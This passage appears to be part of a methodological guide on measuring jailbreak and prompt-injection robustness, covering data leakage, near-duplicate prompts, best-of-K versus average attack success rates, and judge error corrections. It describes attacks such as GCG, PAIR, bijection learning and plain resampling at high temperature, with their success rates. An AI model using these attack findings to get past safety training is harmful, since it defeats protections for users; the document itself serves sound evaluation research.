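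A defence can also learn the wording that attacks aim for. Many attacks search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here's", and HarmBench supplies a phrase for each request. Beyer and colleagues measured how probable such a phrase was as a reply to a harmless request for a blog post. It was extremely improbable for several models with extra safety training, and they suspect that the training data contained similar phrases. If so, attacks that aim for the phrase would fail while others still worked. Their example is R2D2, a defence that was trained against one such attack and remains vulnerable to PAIR. The experiment identifies a way for leakage to occur, but it did not measure success rates, so it does not show how much the leakage inflates robustness.

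If a dataset contains many variants of one prompt, they can land on both sides of the split even after exact copies are removed. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt on the same side. It also publishes checksums of the files, which would expose any later change to the split. The *Gate AI* procedure runs cross-validation twice, once dividing individual prompts at random and once keeping related prompts together. The gap between the two scores estimates how much shared material inflates the score from the random division.

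### Why more splits stop helping

Suppose a fixed template always breaks the same 50 of 100 prompts. A researcher tests it 1,000 times, each time on a new random 20 of the 100 prompts. The scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.3 points for their average. That is too small for estimating the template's success rate on similar new prompts, because the researcher still has only 100 prompts. The true standard error for that estimate is 5 points, the same as for one test on all 100.

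Dividing by √1,000 fails because the test sets overlap, so their scores are correlated. When the method involves learning, the training sets overlap too. In repeated 80/20 splits, any two training sets share 80% of their prompts on average.

In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Let J be the number of splits, σ² the variance of the score from one split, and ρ the correlation between the scores from two splits. The average of the J scores has variance:

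σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The first part doesn't shrink as J grows. The researcher also cannot see σ² directly. The observed variance across splits, S², averages only (1 − ρ)σ², because anything the scores have in common cancels out of the differences between them. Rewriting the formula in terms of S² turns the multiplier into 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). Since ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data used for testing, which gives:

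corrected variance = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²

For ten 80/20 splits, the multiplier is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 instead of 0.10, so the corrected standard error is √3.5, or 1.9, times the naive one. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across splits, the results are:

| Number of 80/20 splits | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
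| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 30 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

In the template example, the corrected formula gives 10 × √(0.001 + 0.25) = 5.0 points, which is right. For a trained detector, the formula is only approximate, because the substitute for ρ assumes the result on a test prompt depends on the number of training prompts but not on which prompts they are. Nadeau and Bengio note that the estimate can be too high or too low.

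They also tried the correction in a simulation, drawing 500 sets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset and comparing two simple classifiers on each. Their significance tests should have produced a false alarm 10% of the time. The uncorrected test on repeated splits had a much higher false alarm rate, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits added little power to detect real differences.

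In five-fold cross-validation, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets share three-quarters of their prompts. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula for the variance of a cross-validation score is correct on average for every possible distribution of data. They also found that formulas that ignore the overlap can grossly underestimate the variance. Approximations can still be useful, but any error bar on a cross-validation score depends on some assumption about the data.

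### Detectors tested on unfamiliar attacks

Every random split puts the same kinds of prompt in the test set as in the training set, however many splits a researcher averages. Three studies compare random splits with held-out groups. Akhi withheld types of attack, as did Kirch and colleagues, while Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, withheld one whole dataset at a time. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

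| Study | Measure | Random split | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi | Accuracy | 100% | 75.5% |
| Kirch and colleagues, five models | Accuracy | From about 70% to over 80% | Typically under 70% |
| Fomin, four models | AUC | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.829 to 0.920 |

Akhi built the prompts from shared templates, and 70.1% of the prompts in the random test began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The held-out test used new documents, attack wording and attack types, so the 25-point drop could have more than one cause. The new wording probably accounts for little of it, because the detector caught every reworded attack of two familiar types but only 18.2% of attacks disguised with encodings or reversed text. Adding 24 examples of the two main missing types to the training data raised performance on a related part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

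The 75.5% also depends on the mix of prompts. Attacks of an unseen type made up 40% of Akhi's test set, and a larger share would have lowered the accuracy. Akhi reports a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three training seeds, but this leaves out the choice of which attack types to withhold. (Labelling everything malicious would have scored 66%.)

Kirch and colleagues withheld each of the ten most successful attacks from training in turn. On some withheld attacks, the probes scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing because half of the examples were successful jailbreaks. Accuracy was consistently higher for only one of the five models, which was from the Mistral family. Both of their tests used the same 300 harmful requests, so a request could appear in training with one attack and in testing with another. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a new attack but not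 of a new request.

In Fomin's experiment, a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The collection had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, six of which contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. These single-type datasets do not fully explain the gap in the detector's accuracy, since there was also a 12.5-point gap on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies changed the held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to removing the gap.

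Fomin's results also show how misleading an error bar can be when it treats each prompt as an independent observation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the held-out AUC was 0.912, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, but accuracy on the individual datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a set of harmless instructions. An estimate of how well the detector would do on another dataset should count each dataset as one observation. The 17 accuracies (Fomin merged two of the datasets) average 80.6% with a standard deviation of 16.4 points, so the standard error is 16.4/√17 = 4.0 points and the 95% interval is about ±8 points. Treating the 105,000 prompts as independent gives ±0.2 points. Even the ±8 is rough, because the training sets overlap and the datasets are not a random sample.

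### What released detectors had already seen

Anyone testing a detector that another team released has to find out what was in its training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released detectors on three benchmarks and searched the training data of the two detectors whose data was public enough to search. One detector, PIGuard, had been trained on data that included 1,116 full inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacks arrive through an AI agent's software tools. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

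Overlap in the attack text alone didn't have this effect. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in the InjecAgent collection, but as short prompts. When Liu inserted all 62 into the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The format of the training examples seems to have mattered more than the attack strings, so a search for copied strings could miss the overlap that inflates a score. Liu's search also could detect only exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

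A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Biswas set a threshold for each of three detectors so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same thresholds on the other datasets. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

Prompts in a held-out dataset may also appear in the data used to build a defence. *Chain of Risk* (2026) built a defence from a pool of about 43,000 prompts, with near-duplicates removed, and tested it on a held-out part of the pool and on four other datasets. The pool included JailbreakBench, and the four other datasets included AdvBench, which shares 18 prompts with JailbreakBench. Researchers therefore need to check for duplicates between the pool and the other datasets, as well as within each.

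Fomin adds that a held-out test will understate the drop in real use if the withheld dataset was built with the same methods as the others. Such a test also doesn't cover an attacker who studies the detector and adapts.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Near-duplicates within a test set make it less informative than its size suggests. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

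Like repeated responses to one prompt, near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision:

effective n = n² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs)

The sum covers every ordered pair, including each prompt with itself. For 100 unrelated prompts, the sum and the effective size are both 100. If the list is 50 unrelated prompts that each appear twice, the sum is 200 and the effective size is 50. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a weighted version of this formula to discount jailbreaks assembled from the same components.

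*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 200 harmful questions, of which 38 are near-copies of others. The paper puts the effective size at 162 and concludes that ordinary intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. That calculation is right for an average that leaves out the 38 copies, but the reported averages include all 200 questions. The largest group has 12 versions of one question, which counts 12 times. If the versions always gave the same result, the correlations over all ordered pairs of questions, including each question with itself, would sum to 486. The effective size would be 200²/486, or 82, and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between near-copies.

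Clustered standard errors also handle this problem if the evaluator treats each group of near-duplicates as one cluster. Deleting the copies is simpler, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because a subject with 12 versions then counts once instead of 12 times.

### Subsets that differ from paper to paper

Using fewer prompts from a benchmark can save a lot of computing. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to the request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. (One forward pass produces one token of text.) PAIR, another attack, can need 60,000. Some researchers instead choose a subset to focus on harder prompts or to remove poor ones.

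The evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts that Beyer and colleagues cite are therefore hard to compare. If every team had drawn its subset at random, a reader could calculate the expected disagreement between their results, as in the AdvBench example above. When the selection rule is undocumented, the reader can't do this or check whether the test prompts overlap with those used to train a defence. Using a subset also saves less work than it seems to, because the next team has to rerun the older attacks on its own subset to make a fair comparison.

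The selection rule can also change the size of the differences between models. *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports that smaller versions of its benchmark showed larger safety differences between four models but gave less stable results. The filter used to shrink the benchmark favours prompts that jailbreak more models, so the smaller versions are probably also harder.

Beyer and colleagues think it is safest to report results on the full dataset. When that takes too many resources, they propose giving each new dataset a small, fixed development split. Researchers would use the split for quick trials and the full set for their main claims. HarmBench's official validation and test prompts already come close to this. To prevent leakage, Beyer and colleagues also want fixed, separate prompts for training and testing defences, and new held-out prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter.

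The main risk they see in the proposal is that readers and reviewers will come to accept results from the development split alone. Researchers would then have less reason to run the full test, and the literature would fragment further. They suggest that a benchmark's documentation state which claims each part can support, and that reviewers require results on the full set for important claims.

They also acknowledge that 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. Earlier work on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, found that 100 carefully selected questions could reliably approximate a model's full score. It's less clear that this would work for jailbreaks, because a subset that reproduces the scores of existing attacks may not reproduce the score of an attack that succeeds on different prompts.

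## Average, best-of-K and all-of-K success rates

When researchers make several attempts at each prompt, they can average the results to get a success rate. Some papers instead count a prompt as broken if any attempt succeeded, and a few count it only if every attempt did. All three figures are called attack success rate, but they can differ by more than 80 percentage points on the same attempts.

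### Three rules for the same attempts

In the small table of four prompts and three seeds, the average success rate is 50%. The best-of-3 rate, which counts a prompt if it succeeds with any seed, is 75%. The all-of-3 rate is 25% because only one of the four prompts succeeded with every seed.

Collecting more data will not bring these figures together, because they estimate different quantities. If a prompt has success probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K, and the chance that all K succeed is p^K. Taking means over the prompts gives:

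average = mean of p

best-of-K = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^K

all-of-K = mean of p^K

The three rates are equal when K is 1. As K grows, the best-of-K rate rises towards the share of prompts that can ever succeed, and the all-of-K rate falls towards the share that always succeed. The average does not depend on K, so extra attempts only make its estimate more precise.

Two models with the same average can differ greatly under the other rules:

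| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.1 on every prompt | 1 on a tenth of the prompts, 0 on the rest |
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| Best-of-20 | 88% | 10% |
| All-of-20 | about 0% | 10% |

Someone who tries each request 20 times can get model A to comply with about 88% of them, but model B with only 10%. These are the highest and lowest best-of-20 rates possible for a set of prompts with an average success rate of 10%, and where a set falls between them depends on how evenly the successes are spread over the prompts.

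The spread in success rate across seeds helps show which case applies. On 100 prompts, model A's success rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, while model B's never changes. A paper that publishes only the average over seeds leaves out this evidence.

### A best-of-392 rate against a one-attempt rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published comparison mixed two of these rules. A 2023 paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. The paper reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to the request. Its researchers judged one response per prompt for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses per prompt under each of 49 settings, used a trained classifier to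 pick the most promising of the 392, and judged that one.

The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate. If every prompt were equally hard, a 0.6% chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest scoring GCG on 392 of the 500 strings that its search passes through.

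A fair comparison could match attacks on compute instead of number of attempts. At 250 tokens each, 392 responses would take about 98,000 forward passes per prompt, well under half of GCG's 256,000, so Generation Exploitation may well have used less compute. But we can't tell from the published rates whether varying the settings achieved anything that plain retrying would not.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with the original 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The average success rate stayed mostly flat, near 20%, while the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out as the temperature rose. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because some prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a prompt with a small chance on each try will probably succeed at least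 once in 49 tries.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest always fail. The average and best-of-49 success rates are then both 20%. At a higher temperature, the same 20 prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The average is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 94%.

Retrying an unaltered request can also work nearly as often as much more elaborate attacks. An earlier study counted a jailbreak method as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave its baseline, the unaltered request, only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2, and it succeeded on 83% of the study's 160 prompts against Llama 2 7B. The best of the study's 17 methods scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. Different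 judges scored the two sets of results, and the prompts are easy. The study's own baseline succeeded on 31% of them with a single attempt, and some of the requests break no usage policy. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is, but it is good evidence that the original baseline was too weak. Chouldechova and colleagues ask that any new attack scored by a best-of-K rule first beat plain resampling.

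### Average, worst case or reproducible successes

Researchers disagree about which of the three rates an evaluation should report, in large part because they have different decisions in mind.

The average describes what happens when people ask once. If a model receives a million harmful requests like those in the test, and 10% of single attempts succeed, it will give about 100,000 harmful answers, whether the successes are spread out as in model A or concentrated as in model B. This requires test prompts that resemble the requests people really send, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues also attach to claims about real-world use. The average is also convenient for comparing systems across papers, because averages over 5 and 50 attempts per prompt estimate the same quantity, whereas best-of-5 and best-of-50 rates are not comparable.

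Those who want the worst case argue that an attacker does not stop at the first refusal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, point out that attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one to work. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters of the request did worse than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who saw only one-attempt rates would have worried about the wrong attack. Qi and colleagues made a similar case for training runs, arguing that the worst of five reruns mattered more than the mean.

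The worst-case view assumes that attempts take little effort, that nobody blocks the attacker, and that the attacker can recognise a success. The last assumption seems mostly sound. When Chouldechova and colleagues let a separate classifier choose among the responses, as an attacker might, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge chose. The other two assumptions depend on where the model runs. A company can suspend an account after 20 suspicious requests, but nobody can limit the attempts on a model that the attacker has downloaded. A best-of-K rate is therefore informative only if some real attacker could make K attempts.

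A large K also makes it harder to tell systems apart. Of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge that Feng and colleagues tested, eight had best-of-1,000 rates above 90%. A judge's false alarms accumulate over attempts too, so part of a high best-of-K rate may come from failed attacks that the judge marked as successes.

Monteuuis and colleagues use the all-of-K rule to count only successes that hold up when repeated. A one-off success may be the judge's mistake, and another laboratory may be unable to reproduce it. The rule is a sensible filter for bug reports, or for a list of prompts that developers rerun after every update. It is far too forgiving as a measure of safety, because a request that succeeds 90% of the time will usually count as unbroken under the all-of-20 rule.

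| Decision | Rate that informs it |
|---|---|
| Which of two models gives fewer harmful answers in ordinary use | Average |
| Whether to release a model, or how many tries to allow each account | Best-of-K, with K set by what an attacker could afford |
| Which successes to put in a bug report or a regression test | All-of-K |

A researcher who saves the outcome of every attempt can calculate the average, best-of-K and all-of-K success rates, but few papers allow a reader to do so. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation, so they had to run new experiments instead of reanalysing old ones.

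### Estimating a best-of-K rate

The obvious way to estimate a best-of-5 rate is to make five attempts at every prompt and count the prompts with a success. If the researcher has made more than five, this wastes some of them. Suppose there are M attempts at a prompt and c of them succeeded. Choosing K of the M at random gives a set with no successes with probability C(M − c, K)/C(M, K), with C defined as in the binomial formula. The estimate for the prompt is therefore:

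1 − C(M − c, K)/C(M, K)

and the best-of-K rate is its average over prompts. With ten attempts and one success, the best-of-5 estimate is 50%, because the successful attempt falls in half of all possible sets of five.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, include a short proof. Each set of K attempts consists entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^K, so the average over all such sets has that expected value too. (Research on programming and mathematics calls the best-of-K rate "pass@k", and most of the statistical work uses that name.)

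The plug-in estimate of the best-of-K rate, 1 − (1 − c/M)^K, replaces p in the formula with the observed rate c/M. It is too low on average. With p = 0.1, the true best-of-5 rate is 41%, but the plug-in estimate from ten attempts averages 35%. This happens because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K is steep near zero and then flattens out, so an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

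The bias becomes severe when K is much larger than M. Feng and colleagues used the plug-in formula as a baseline for predicting best-of-1,000 rates from 100 attempts per prompt, and it underestimated them by 12 points on average. In one case it gave 77% when the true figure was 93%. The formula assigns a success rate of zero to every prompt that failed in all 100 attempts, although many of these prompts succeed within 1,000.

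Unbiased estimates can still be noisy, especially when K equals M, because each prompt then gives only one yes-or-no result. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give the variance for one prompt in that case as (1 − p)^M − (1 − p)^(2M), compared with p(1 − p)/M for the average. For 100 prompts that each succeed 1% of the time, with 100 attempts per prompt, the average is 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between reruns. The best-of-100 rate is 63%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Making 500 attempts per prompt and applying the formula above would reduce the best-of-100 standard deviation to about 1.7 points.

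Error bars for a wider population of prompts treat each prompt's estimate as one observation, as they do for an average. When K equals M, every observation is a one or a zero, so the Wilson interval applies. Resampling the attempts can give very misleading intervals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a best-of-100 evaluation in *Depth, Not Breadth* and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rate in only 4% of datasets.

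These formulas all assume independent attempts. For an attack such as PAIR, they apply if each attempt is a complete new search, but not if K counts the steps within one search, because each rewording depends on the model's earlier replies.

### Predicting the effect of more attempts

The unbiased estimate exists only when K is no larger than M. Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate on 100 prompts therefore takes at least 100,000 attempts. Several groups have tried to predict such rates from fewer attempts.

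For a single prompt, the chance that all K attempts fail shrinks exponentially as K grows. The average over many prompts shrinks more slowly because attempts on the hardest prompts keep failing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that, for a jailbreak that tries many random variations of a request, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a researcher can fit the line to results at small K and extend it to estimate the success rate at large K.

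Kazdan and colleagues explain why extrapolating from a fitted line often fails. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. Ordinary line-fitting assumes independent errors with equal variance. The power law may also hold only at values of K larger than those in the data. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

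A second method models the prompts. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution and chooses the distribution's two parameters, α and β, to best explain the number of successes on each prompt. Under this model, the share of prompts still unbroken after K attempts falls roughly in proportion to K^(−α) when K is large. Feng and colleagues apply that rate of decline to the measured best-of-M rate:

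predicted best-of-K = 1 − (1 − best-of-M) × (M/K)^α

Suppose that 70% of prompts break within 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That share falls from 30% to 12%, so the predicted best-of-1,000 rate is 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 HarmBench prompts. The best-of-1,000 rates they predicted from 100 attempts per prompt differed from the measured rates by 1.7 points on average and by 6 points at worst. They also reversed the calculation to predict how many attempts an attack would need to break 95% of the prompts. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466 attempts and measured 484, predicted 382 and measured 320, and predicted 197 and measured 223.

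Kazdan and colleagues tested the same kind of model on programming problems, mathematics problems and AdvBench jailbreaks. Its estimates were closer than those of the older methods to the rates calculated from 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt. They also changed how attempts are divided among prompts. They calculate that the most informative prompts for estimating a best-of-K rate have a success probability near 1/(2K), or 0.5% when K is 100. These are much harder than the borderline prompts that are most informative for an average. Their procedure therefore repeatedly gives more attempts to the prompts with the fewest successes. In simulations this helped most when a few prompts were far harder than the rest, but they could not isolate its benefit on the real datasets.

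Any such prediction depends on the assumed distribution, as models A and B show. With one attempt per prompt, jailbreaks succeed on a tenth of the prompts for both models, so a tester couldn't tell whether the best-of-20 rate is 88% or 10%, however many prompts they used. A second attempt per prompt would separate these two models, because all of B's successes would repeat and only a tenth of A's would, but other pairs of models would still look identical. Singh and Singh prove that for any M and any larger K, two distributions of success probabilities exist that give the same results with M attempts per prompt but have different best-of-K rates.

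They measured this ambiguity on published data in which Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of problems. The 8B model's best-of-1,000 rate on mathematics was 93%. If a tester had made only 16 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, the results would have been compatible with any best-of-1,000 rate from 83% to 99.9%. With 64 attempts, the range would have been 93.2% to 93.4%. A real test has far fewer problems, so its range is wider.

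The beta model did reasonably well on the same data. When fitted to the results expected from 64 attempts per problem, it predicted best-of-1,000 rates within about four percentage points in all four cases. Its relative error on rare failures was much larger. For a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the share left unsolved by a factor of more than 85. The actual share was only 0.2%, so this barely affected the predicted success rate. These were not jailbreak data, but the same weakness would matter when using the model to estimate how many prompts would still fail for a very persistent attacker.

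Singh and Singh want papers to report such forecasts separately from direct estimates and to test them against a larger number of attempts than the fit used. A researcher with 200 attempts per prompt could fit the model to the first 50 and check its prediction for 200 before relying on its prediction for 1,000.

### Averaging over attack settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the instructions given to the rewording model or the number of rounds it may use. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers usually report results for only one or a few settings. They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts. For PAIR, they tried three sets of instructions, each with one, two or three rounds. For bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code, they tried 36 combinations of the code's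 difficulty and the number of examples.

| Attack and model | Settings | Mean over settings | Best setting | Broken by any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

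They propose reporting two figures alongside the best success rate. The first is the gap between the best and mean rates divided by the best rate, which is 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral and 0.80 for bijection learning. The second is the share of prompts for which the attack succeeded under at least one setting.

A mean over settings is a weaker quantity than a mean over seeds because it depends on which settings the researcher chose to list. Seeds are interchangeable draws from one process, so adding more of them brings the average closer to a fixed value. In the bijection test on Mistral, only the easiest of six difficulty levels worked well. The six settings at that level average 66%, while all 36 settings average 16%. Neither figure is more correct, and adding settings that hardly ever work would push the mean towards zero without making anyone safer, because an attacker would not use them.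 A mean over settings therefore needs a stated reason for its list and its weights, and Maple and colleagues ask authors to specify the distribution they averaged over.

They also argue that the best setting's success rate understates the threat, because different settings break different prompts. An attacker who tries PAIR's three sets of instructions in turn breaks 88% of the prompts on Mistral, compared with 69% for the best single set. They therefore reject the objection that the best setting is what counts because it shows what an attacker can do, though they agree that it should stay in the report.

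This last comparison has the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues identified. Each setting was tried once on each prompt, so the attacker gets several attempts per prompt in the 88% figure but only one in the 69% figure. Part of the gain may come from retrying. Three runs of the best set of instructions would break between 69% of the prompts, if the same ones broke every time, and 97%, if every prompt had an independent 69% chance of breaking on each run. Because 88% is within that range, the experiment cannot show how much the variety of instructions contributed. Running the best setting three times on the same prompts would show this.

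Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label "Top-1" is used for both "best setting" and "any setting" success rates. One paper reports the success rate of the single template that works best over all prompts, while another counts a prompt as a success if any template works on it. For PAIR on Mistral, the first method gives 69% and the second 88%.

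## Comparison experiments: errors that averaging leaves in place

The variation measured so far is mostly random error, which differs between repetitions and partly cancels in an average. Systematic error is the same in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce it. For example, a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance does so with every seed. Leakage and mismatched scoring rules, covered earlier, are also systematic errors. To find such errors, researchers have to change the judge, the code or the prompts and compare the results.

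*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts. Eight language models acted as judges, labelling each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish from the same written instructions. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the responses three times and gave compliance rates between 16.6% and 17.0%, even though its labels changed between passes for 12.1% of the responses. Across the eight judges, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

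The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.9% around the lowest rate and 22% to 28% around the highest. The 900 prompts come from only 100 requests, but the intervals would not overlap even with n = 100. At least one of them must be far from the true rate, and more seeds would only make that interval narrower.

### How judge errors change the success rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, so its accuracy takes two numbers to describe. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If the true success rate is α, real successes contribute TPR × α to the measured rate and real failures contribute FPR × (1 − α):

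expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the judge's TPR is 90%, its FPR is 10% and the true success rate is 25%. The expected measured ASR is then 22.5% + 7.5% = 30%. The judge misses a tenth of the successes and miscounts a tenth of the failures as successes, but failures are three times as common, so the measured rate is too high. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 50%, and above that the judge understates the success rate. A perfect defence would have an expected measured ASR of 10%.

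Adding prompts makes the ordinary confidence interval narrower and less likely to contain the true rate:

| Prompts | 95% interval around 30% | Chance that the interval contains the true 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 81% |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | 32% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 7% |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | under 1% |

A comparison can still rank two systems correctly if the judge has the same error rates on both. The expected gap between their measured rates is then the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 in this example, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one on average.

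### When a judge errs more on one system

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on each system measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. With 1,000 prompts per system, the 14-point gap would be more than six standard errors, even though the true success rates are the same.

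This can happen with real models. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own automated judge. Under automated judging, o1 failed on about 12.5% of the requests and Claude on 21.1%, a difference with a p-value of 0.004. Under human judging, the failure rates were 8% and 10%, with a p-value of 0.38. (They read the automated figures off a chart, so those are approximate.)

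Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In another published result that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge.

The wording that an attack produces can also mislead a judge. Bin Safi's instructions listed fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and several of the attacks hide a harmful answer inside a story. Three of the smaller judges labelled most such answers evasive. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled none of a second set of 900 responses as compliance, yet agreed with Gemini on 78.0% of the labels. Gemini labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a judge that answered "refusal" every time would have agreed almost as often. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of responses given each label, which would show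 that a category was missing without any human labelling.

### Correcting for judge error

If the two error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a measured rate of 30%, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

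The correction widens the error bar for two reasons. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies the random error in the measured rate, and the error rates themselves are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. With n test responses, and human labels for m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, it is:

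[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

For the example, with one response to each prompt:

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Measured rate of 30%, 100 prompts | 4.6 points |
| Corrected rate of 25%, judge's error rates known exactly | 5.7 points |
| Corrected rate, error rates estimated from 50 successes and 50 failures | 7.1 points |
| The same 100 human labels, unlimited test prompts | 4.2 points |

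Rerunning the attack cannot reduce the standard error below 4.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. When the success rate is low, most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so labelling more failures helps most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Here the best division is 75 failures and 25 successes, which lowers the 7.1 points to 6.8.

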